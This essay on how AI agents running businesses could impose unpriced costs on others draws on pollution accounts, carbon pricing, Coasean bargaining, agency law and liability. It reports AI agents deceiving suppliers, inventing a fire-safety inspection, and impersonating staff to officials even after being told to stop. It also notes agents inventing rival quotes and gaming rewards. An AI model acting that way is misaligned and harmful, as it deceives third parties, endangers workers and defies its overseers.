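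A few industries caused more air pollution damage than they added in value, including solid waste combustion, sewage treatment, stone quarrying, marinas, and power plants that burned oil or coal. Coal-fired plants did the most damage in total, between 0.8 and 5.6 times their value added. The range is wide because the estimate depends on how dangerous fine particles are assumed to be and how much a longer life is assumed to be worth. Coal plants already needed permits for their sulphur dioxide, so part of the harm had a price, but most of it did not.

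A ratio above one suggests that an industry should pollute less, but does not mean that it should close. Value added leaves out what customers would have paid beyond the market price, and a city would be far worse off without sewage treatment. Total damage was about $184 billion in 2002, under 2 per cent of national income. Large unpriced harm was concentrated in a small part of the economy, and most industries did damage worth much less than what they produced, although the main accounts left out climate change and water pollution.

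The firms in all these industries were run by people who could have found out about the smoke and often did. The accounts show how much unpriced harm ordinary profit-seeking can cause, but not whether an AI agent in charge of a coal plant would cause more or less of it.

### Language models in charge of real shops

Most of the evidence about AI agents comes from Andon Labs, which runs real businesses as well as the simulated vending machine. Its *Safety Report* (2025) covers seven vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies, with six models, more than 500 users and over $14,000 in sales. The agents chose the stock, prices and suppliers, and customers could send them requests on Slack, a workplace messaging service. None of the agents made a meaningful profit, even though staff regularly stepped in to help.

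The most expensive mistakes benefited the customers. During a "happy hour", an agent running on Claude 4 Sonnet sold one man $50,000 of store credit for $1,000, then let him pay the $1,000 out of that credit. It also agreed to sell a Tesla Cybertruck for $1. When someone asked whether the offer was viable, the agent calculated that goods it had sold for $40 would cost about $493,000, and it eventually cancelled the orders. These losses were mostly on paper, and would have fallen on the owner. The AI Incident Database's *Andon Labs* page also lists a report of financial losses at a vending machine in the offices of *The Wall Street Journal* in December 2025.

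In Vending-Bench, agents deceived suppliers and refused refunds to raise their balance, but the agents selling to real customers gave money away through a similar market interface. Andon Labs blames this on training that rewards a model for being a helpful chatbot. The customers were also unusual, since many worked at AI companies and tried to trick the agents several times a day. Reminding an agent of its profit goal made it more careful. The contrast between the two groups of agents is further evidence that the interface alone does not determine how an agent behaves.

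Pleasing customers could still put other people at risk. When an Andon Labs employee asked for the latest monthly safety inspection of a machine, an agent running on the small model gpt-oss-20b invented one, with a link and a finding of no fire hazards. The model wrote in its reasoning that it could not guarantee the link was real, "but it's fine". If an office had relied on the inspection, its workers would have faced a danger that would not have shown up in sales figures.

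Human approval prevented some of the agents' other mistakes from reaching anyone. One agent, tricked by a customer who claimed a budget of $1 million, wrote to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to ask about licensing algorithms, but a reviewer stopped the email. Other customers copied an employee's Slack profile and persuaded an agent to sell MacBooks for $5 each, but nobody placed the final order. Outside harm was therefore small partly because Andon Labs supervised the agents. The agents paid a fee when staff restocked a machine or placed an order, but Andon Labs describes no fee for reading their messages, so even a profitable agent's accounts might have left out part of the cost of running it safely.

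In April 2026 Andon Labs opened a shop in San Francisco run by an AI agent called Luna. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that Luna received $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit. It soon placed large, unnecessary orders and made mistakes in the staff schedule. Luna hired two full-time workers, but according to Fortune (2026), Andon Labs formally employs them and guarantees their pay. The guarantee protects them from some of the financial risk of Luna's mistakes, but not from poor scheduling.

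The OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an entry in an international monitor of AI incidents, lists more serious complaints, including surveillance of employees and false statements about what Luna had done in the shop. But software wrote the summary, and it gives few details, so it is a reason to investigate rather than good evidence of harm.

The company's café in Stockholm provides clearer examples of burdens on outsiders. It opened the same month under an agent called Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini. AP's *The barista is human* (2026) reported in May that the café had taken more than $5,700 in sales but had less than $5,000 left. Some of the waste was obvious. Willison (2026), a software developer, quotes Andon Labs' account of Mona ordering 120 eggs for a café with no stove and 22.5 kilos of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches.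 The baristas displayed such purchases on a "Hall of Shame" shelf.

The café paid for the eggs, so that mistake appeared in its accounts. Other mistakes took up people's time, which nobody billed for. Mona applied to the police for an outdoor seating permit and enclosed a sketch of a street it had never seen, which the police sent back. When it made a mistake with an order, it often sent suppliers several emails headed "EMERGENCY" to change or cancel the order. Sprudge, a coffee news site, reports that Mona often messaged staff outside working hours and sometimes missed the deadline for ordering bread, so staff had to take sandwiches off the menu.

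Suppliers and staff can respond through their contracts. A bakery could charge for late changes or stop selling to the café, and a barista could ask for more pay or leave. The police, however, have to deal with every application they receive. If an officer whose time costs the public $60 an hour spends 20 minutes on a useless sketch, the public loses $20, and the café's only penalty is a delay to its permit. The loss from one café is trivial, but an agent can send applications at almost no cost, and ten thousand agents that each sent one bad sketch would use up $200,000 of police time.

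Mona also deceived officials because it expected the deception to work. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports that Mona wrote to the alcohol licensing department under the names of Andon Labs employees, reasoning that officials would answer a human faster. After someone told it to stop, it did the same under another colleague's name. This was a small-scale instrumental harm that relied on knowledge of officials not found in any price list.

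The café also served customers who chose to buy its coffee, and it created jobs. OECD's *AI-Managed Café in Stockholm Raises Labor and Ethical Concerns* (2026), another computer-generated summary, is inconsistent about harm to workers, since it mentions violations of their rights but also says no direct harm has occurred. Most of the details come from Andon Labs, which set up the café to expose failures and has reason to publicise the amusing ones. These details are good evidence that such problems occur, but not of how often an ordinary business run by an AI agent would cause them.

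Willison objects that the officials and suppliers never agreed to take part in the experiment. He wants a person to check any message that affects outsiders before an agent sends it, much as a reviewer did with the email to MIT. A café employee, rather than the police, would then have to spend time catching the bad sketch.

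## Evidence from policies that put a price on harm

Much of the harm in real markets came from costs that nobody was charged for. An obvious remedy is a corrective tax, which charges for each extra unit of an activity what that unit costs other people. If the smelter's agent has only one way to make metal, a charge of $30 a tonne leads it to the best output, 50 tonnes. But if it can also use the cheaper process that does $60 of harm a tonne, its choice depends on exactly what the town taxes.

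| The town's tax | Profit, original process | Profit, dirtier process | Agent's choice | Social surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $3,200 | $4,050 | Dirtier | −$1,350 |
| Equal to each process's harm ($30 and $60 a tonne) | $1,250 | $450 | Original | $1,250 |
| $30 a tonne on both | $1,250 | $1,800 | Dirtier | $0 |
| $30 a tonne on the original process only | $1,250 | $4,050 | Dirtier | −$1,350 |

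Under the flat tax, the agent makes 60 tonnes with the dirtier process. Its $1,800 profit and the town's $1,800 in revenue together equal the $3,600 of harm.

In the last row, the town measures the familiar smoke but not a new pollutant from the other, dirtier process. With no tax, switching to that process would raise the agent's profit by $850. Taxing only the familiar smoke increases that gain to $2,800, so an incomplete tax gives the agent a stronger reason to look for processes whose harm nobody measures.

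The tax does not have to be perfect. If the agent can use only the original process, a tax of $15, half the true harm, still achieves three quarters of the possible improvement. If both processes are available and the original is taxed correctly, the agent chooses the original as long as the tax on the dirtier one is above $40. The town also doesn't need to know the smelter's costs, which are the kind of local knowledge Hayek thought no official could collect.

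Under a corrective tax, the agent does not need to know how much harm each process does, but whoever sets the tax needs a rough estimate, including for processes the agent has not yet invented.

### Sulphur permits

The best-known attempt to price pollution began with a 1990 US law on sulphur dioxide from power plants. The government limited total emissions and issued tradable permits, one for each ton. Plants had to install continuous monitors in their chimneys and pay a penalty of $2,000 for each ton they emitted without a permit. A manager could decide what to do from prices alone. If a permit cost $150 and low-sulphur coal avoided a ton of emissions for $100, switching to that coal saved $50 per ton.

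Schmalensee and Stavins (2013), in *The SO₂ Allowance Trading System*, report that SO₂ emissions from power plants fell by 36 per cent between 1990 and 2004, although coal-fired generation rose by 25 per cent. This comparison over time does not isolate the effect of the permits. Railway deregulation had made low-sulphur coal from Wyoming cheaper to ship east, and some plants would have switched to it even without the permits.

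The law's main purpose was to protect lakes and forests from acid rain. Most of the benefit turned out to be longer human lives, because sulphur dioxide forms fine particles that people breathe in. The managers didn't need to know this, but the people who set the limit didn't fully know it either and might have chosen a stricter one if they had.

A ton of sulphur also does more harm upwind of a city than upwind of a desert, yet each permit covered one ton emitted anywhere. *The impact of trading on the costs and benefits of the Acid Rain Program* (Chan, Chupp, Cropper and Muller, 2018) compares actual emissions in 2002 with estimated emissions without trading. It finds that trading shifted emissions towards the more crowded eastern states, which raised health damage by roughly $2 billion that year. It puts the saving in compliance costs, compared with a uniform standard, at only about a tenth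 of that. By most estimates the programme as a whole was still worth many times its cost, but it was flawed in the same way as the town's flat tax, because it put a single price on unequal harms.

### Carbon prices

Evidence on carbon prices covers many more schemes. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of ex-post evaluations* (Döbbeling-Hildebrandt, Miersch and Khanna, 2024) combined 483 estimates from 80 studies of 21 schemes. Each study estimated what emissions would have been without the price, for example by comparing firms inside a scheme with similar firms outside it. At least 17 of the schemes reduced emissions, by between 5 and 21 per cent. Journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect, and correcting for this lowered the range to 4 to 15 per cent.

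Green's earlier review, *Does carbon pricing reduce emissions?* (2021), examined 37 studies and found that reductions were generally between zero and 2 per cent a year. The two reviews' results are closer than they appear, because Green gives an annual rate and the other review gives a total. A cut of 1 per cent a year adds up to about 5 per cent after five years.

A more serious challenge concerns the quality of the studies. In *The Power of Carbon Pricing*, Brodeur, Rose and colleagues (2026) re-examine the 2024 analysis and a press release about it headed "Carbon pricing works". They apply the analysis's own criteria for whether a study had enough data and a sound method for inferring cause. A study with too little data can exaggerate the effect of a carbon price. Suppose the price cuts emissions by 5 per cent, but the study's margin of error is 8 percentage points either way. The study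 can report a statistically significant cut only if its estimate is above 8 per cent, so any significant cut it reports is too large.

Finding a fair comparison is also difficult. The European Union's trading scheme covers its large power plants, so few similar plants are outside it. *Mission Accomplished?* (Eslahi, Creti and Sanin, 2025) uses a method that doesn't need an outside control group. *Effects of carbon pricing and other climate policies on CO2 emissions* (Kohlscheen, Moessner and Takats, 2025) instead compares 121 countries, allowing for differences in growth, urbanisation and energy sources, and finds that higher carbon taxes and permit prices reduce emissions. A 2021 working-paper version estimates that an extra $10 a tonne in carbon tax lowers emissions per person by 1.3 per cent at first and 4.6 per cent in the long run. But governments choose their own carbon prices, and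 those that raise them may also be cutting emissions in other ways.

Together, these studies give fairly good evidence that firms respond to a price on harm, but much weaker evidence about how strongly. Most of the prices were low, and PIK's *Carbon pricing works*, the press release that Brodeur and colleagues examine, acknowledges that the research does not yet cover the recent rise in carbon prices. The firms were also run by people, and an AI agent that examines more options might respond more strongly to the same price. A stronger response is good only if the price rewards the right thing.

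Under a Kyoto Protocol carbon market, some chemical plants could earn credits by destroying waste gases that warm the climate. In *Perverse effects of carbon markets on HFC-23 and SF₆ abatement projects in Russia*, Schneider and Kollmuss (2015) found that plants produced unprecedented amounts of these gases once they could earn the credits. Plants earned credits based on how much gas they destroyed, and the cheapest way to destroy more was to produce more.

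### Taxes and limits

The sulphur law fixed the quantity of pollution, and trading set the price. Under a tax, the regulator sets the price and firms choose how much to pollute. In *Prices vs. Quantities*, Weitzman (1974) asked which approach is better when the regulator is unsure of firms' costs.

Suppose the smelter's costs are equally likely to be $10 a tonne higher or lower than the town expected. Under a $30 tax, the agent makes 40 tonnes if costs are high and 60 if they are low, whereas under a 50-tonne limit it makes 50 either way. If each tonne does $30 of harm, 40 and 60 are the right amounts, and the limit wastes $50.

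Now suppose instead that the harm from one more tonne is $30 at an output of 50 tonnes, and rises by $3 with each further tonne. The best outputs are then 47.5 and 52.5 tonnes. The limit loses only $12.50 compared with the best outcome, but the tax loses $112.50, because it lets output swing too far. In general, the expected advantage of a tax over a limit is

$$\Delta=\frac{\sigma^2\,(c-d)}{2c^2}$$

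Here *σ*² is the variance in the firm's costs per tonne, *c* is how fast the firm's gain from another tonne falls as output grows (1 for the smelter), and *d* is how fast the harm from another tonne rises. The tax is better if *c* is larger than *d*. The formula is exact when the gain and the harm from another tonne both change at a steady rate.

Unlike a limit, a tax uses what the agent knows about its own costs. But a limit is the better choice when a little more of something could be disastrous, as with a toxin that is safe only in small doses. A limit also restricts how far the agent's effects extend. Under a tax, an agent that becomes more efficient will produce more and pay the tax on the larger output. If regulators find it hard to predict how quickly AI will reduce costs, *σ*² is large. This doesn't favour either policy, but it increases the loss from choosing the wrong one.

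### Bargaining over the smoke

In *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), the economist Ronald Coase argued that preventing harm to one side harms the other. He discussed a confectioner whose machinery disturbed a doctor next door. Stopping the noise would help the doctor but harm the confectioner. Coase thought the useful question was which harm would be cheaper to avoid.

A tax can fail to produce the best outcome. If $500 of air filters would protect all the smelter's neighbours, the best plan is to fit them and let the smelter make 80 tonnes. That yields a surplus of $2,700, more than twice the surplus from the tax without filters. If the town kept charging $30 a tonne after people fitted the filters, it would hold output at 50 tonnes for no benefit.

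Coase argued that if bargaining cost nothing, the parties would reach an efficient outcome no matter who had the legal right. Without filters, cutting output from 80 tonnes to 50 costs the smelter $450 and saves the neighbours $900. If the smelter has the right to make smoke, the neighbours could pay it $600 to cut back. If the neighbours have the right to clean air, the smelter could pay them at least $1,500 for permission to make 50 tonnes. Output is 50 tonnes either way, but the neighbours are much better off in the second case. Coase thought bargaining had costs in practice, and he wanted economists to study them.

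Krier, in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, argues that AI agents could make such bargains almost free. Krier leads a policy team at Google DeepMind and writes in a personal capacity. In his example, a child with asthma lives on a street that a diesel delivery truck wants to use. The family's agent broadcasts a "clean air fee" for entering the street, and the truck's agent pays it or takes another route. If a neighbour is in labour and needs to reach hospital, everyone's agents drop their prices to clear the way.

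In the smelter example, a bargain that cuts output to 50 tonnes is worth $450 to everyone combined. If the smoke affects 2,400 households, the bargain is worthwhile only if negotiating costs less than about 19 cents per household, compared with the $5 assumed earlier. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, in *The Coasean Singularity?*, expect agents to learn prices, negotiate terms and monitor contracts at very low cost, so reaching 19 cents is plausible.

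Arrow expected neighbours to wait for each other to pay, and low costs would not stop them. If the smelter instead has to buy permission from every household, any one of them can refuse. Even if each of the 2,400 households independently has a 99.9 per cent chance of agreeing, the chance that they all agree is about 9 per cent.

Krier proposes to deal with refusals through a bargaining club. Each household privately enters the least it would accept, and software turns the answers into a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. He argues that people would do best to answer honestly, because exaggerating could prevent the deal and everyone receives the same price.

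Paying every household the same amount can leave some with too little or prevent a deal that would benefit everyone. Suppose three households would accept $100, $200 and $600 for harm from a smelter, and its owner would pay up to $1,200. If the software divides the $900 total equally, the third household gets $300, half of what it needs. If each household gets $600 instead, the total is $1,800, and the owner refuses a deal that could have benefited all four parties. The third household's figure would also set everyone's payment in that case, so it may gain by exaggerating.

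*Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents* (Mailath and Postlewaite, 1990) shows that, for a broad class of group decisions, the chance of a voluntary agreement approaches zero as the group grows, even when agreement would benefit everyone. This happens because each person's valuation is private, and faster communication does not change that. A household's agent might know the household's true valuation, but an agent loyal to the household would have the same reason to exaggerate it. Several models in Andon Labs' vending tests invented rival quotes to get better terms.

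Krier also suggests charging people a percentage of the price they claim, so that an absurd demand becomes expensive. This would discourage bluffing, but the family of the child with asthma would also pay more for reporting its real need.

Krier acknowledges other limits. Society still has to decide who starts with the rights, and a poor farmer may sell the right to pollute at a low price because he needs cash. Courts have to enforce the contracts. Some dangers, such as an engineered pandemic, cannot be priced, and Krier leaves those to the state. Animals and future generations have no agent to bargain for them unless someone provides one.

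### When cheap agents create new costs

The same fall in transaction costs can create externalities. Shahidi and colleagues give the example of job applications. When an agent can write a tailored cover letter with almost no effort from the applicant, each applicant has a reason to send more, and employers have more applications to sort through. A tailored letter also no longer shows that an applicant is serious, because sending one no longer requires the work of writing it.

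Websites have a similar problem with agents that read their pages. Cloudflare, which manages web traffic, has introduced "pay per crawl", which lets site owners charge agents for access. Shahidi and colleagues compare this with a corrective tax. The case is promising because a website can identify many of the agents that visit and refuse those that don't pay, whereas the smelter's neighbours can't refuse the smoke. But a website owner with market power may charge more than the visit costs, as other such sellers do.

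Large platforms could also prevent much of the easy bargaining that Krier describes. Rothschild warns in *Economists can help ensure the AI disruption brings society to the good* that platforms can restrict which agents talk to each other, which would lock in customers and let the platforms capture much of the gain. Agents on an open network would have more chances to bargain over harm, if people could trust the agents they met there.

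### Markets built for agents

Designers could build new markets for agents instead of adding a few prices to existing ones. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, call these new markets "sandbox economies" and describe them partly by their permeability, or how much events inside can affect the world outside. Designers can reduce permeability by giving agents their own currency and restricting its exchange for ordinary money. A crash among trading agents would then be less likely to spread to people's savings.

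This limit on the extent of an agent's effects comes from the barrier between the two economies rather than from the prices inside. Tomašev and colleagues also say that a fully sealed market would be useless, because its agents have to affect the outside world to do anything valuable. They expect a highly permeable agent economy to emerge unless people act together to prevent it, since no single company or government controls how permeable it is.

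A designer can also change whose wishes the prices reflect. Tomašev and colleagues propose giving every user the same amount of agent currency to bid for shared resources such as computing power. The idea comes from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, whose test of fairness is that nobody would prefer another person's purchases and leftover money to their own. Equal budgets would remove the poor family's disadvantage in the grain example, at least for the resources being auctioned.

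The auction would not make everyone equal. More capable agents may bid more skilfully, and people without an agent would have no say unless they were given another way to take part. An auction for computing power also wouldn't charge the winner for pollution from the power station unless somebody added that cost to the price.

Tomašev and colleagues also propose "mission economies", which would pay agents for progress towards a public goal such as slowing climate change. Harm that no ordinary market prices could then affect what an agent earns. But the payments depend on a measure of progress, and the Russian waste gases are an example of what can happen when that measure is wrong. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that agents may deceive or exploit loopholes to collect rewards, and they recommend starting with small projects, such as managing a university's electricity.

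### Duties to people who deal with an agent

The law has long experience of people who act on behalf of others. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, compare the rules for human agents with the way developers train AI. Three rules of agency law protect the third party, meaning the person with whom an agent deals on its principal's behalf:

- If an agent hides the fact that it is acting for someone else, the third party can hold the agent to the contract.
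- If a principal makes an agent appear to have authority, for example by giving him a senior job title, the principal must honour the deals he makes.
- If an agent claims authority it does not have, the third party can sue it for the resulting loss.

The first and third rules rely on the threat of suing the agent, which doesn't deter software that owns nothing. Riedl and Desai also find that current AI training focuses on the user and gives little weight to third parties. They describe bots that book restaurant tables and resell the reservations. If a reservation doesn't sell, the table stays empty and the restaurant may not know whom to charge. Riedl and Desai want developers to train agents to disclose whom they represent. Such a rule would have covered Mona, the café agent that wrote to officials under employees' names.

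These rules protect third parties who deal with the agent, such as the restaurant, but not the smelter's neighbours, who have no contract with anyone. The duty of loyalty may even count against the neighbours. Riedl and Desai give the example of an agent that buys a record player from a more expensive seller because that seller opposes animal cruelty. If the user only wanted a low price, the agent has been disloyal. Likewise, an agent that cut the smelter's output to spare the neighbours would be disloyal to its owner, who would lose $450. Riedl and Desai's duty of loyalty does not extend to breaking the law, so a loyal agent would protect the neighbours only if the law required it.

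### Liability and insurance

Liability puts a price on harm after it happens, which suits accidents better than a tax on each tonne of pollution. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, explained why liability fails when the harm is larger than what the injurer owns. Suppose an AI agent runs a chemical warehouse for a company with $100,000 in assets. An accident would do $1 million of harm, and a safety valve that costs $5,000 a year would cut its annual probability from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. The valve would prevent $10,000 of expected harm a year. But the company can lose only $100,000, so the valve would save it only $1,000 a year in expected liability, and the company won't buy it.

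Under strict liability, where the company pays whether or not it was careless, it would buy the valve only if it had at least $500,000 to lose. Under a negligence rule, where it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, $250,000 would be enough, because buying the valve would free it from liability. With only $100,000 to lose, it wouldn't buy the valve under either rule. The problem could become more common with AI, since an agent needs little equipment and its owner could run it through a company with almost no assets.

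Compulsory insurance can help. If the warehouse had to insure against the full $1 million, a fair premium would be $20,000 a year without the valve and $10,000 with it, so buying the valve would save the company money. This works only if the insurer can check that the valve is installed. The insurance has to be compulsory because a company that can lose only $100,000 has little reason to buy $1 million of cover.

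Checking is the main concern of Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. They argue that AI will make work cheap to do while people's capacity to check it remains scarce. If *L* is the amount of work agents do, *s* the share that people can afford to verify, and *τ* a measure between 0 and 1 of how well the agents follow human intentions, the amount of bad work that gets through is

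$$X=(1-\tau)(1-s)\,L$$

With 1,000 tasks, *s* = 0.6 and *τ* = 0.8, there would be 80 bad tasks. If people checked 90 per cent of the work, the number would fall to 20. Each company pays for its own checking but bears only part of the harm from bad work, so it checks too little. Catalini and colleagues therefore favour strict liability and compulsory insurance, which would give companies more reason to check. They expect AI companies to start competing on how much risk they can insure.

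This argument is theoretical and has no data on actual claims, but parts of the law are already moving in this direction. Shahidi and colleagues cite a 2024 European directive that extends liability for defective products to software and its updates. Tomašev and colleagues go further and suggest treating a group of coordinated agents as a single accountable entity, much like a company, because it may be impossible to tell which agent caused the harm. Such an entity would still need assets or insurance to pay its victims.

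Insurers would also have to solve the knowledge problem. Catalini and colleagues warn that an AI used as a cheap way to check another may share its blind spots. Suppose an agent makes 100 mistakes and a checker with unrelated weaknesses misses 10 of them. A checker built from the same model as the agent might miss 80, and its reports would look just as reassuring. Harm that takes years to appear is even harder to assess, because an insurer may sell thousands of policies before the first claim arrives. Insurers also charge only for harm that someone can claim for, so killing fish that nobody owns would not raise the mine's premium.
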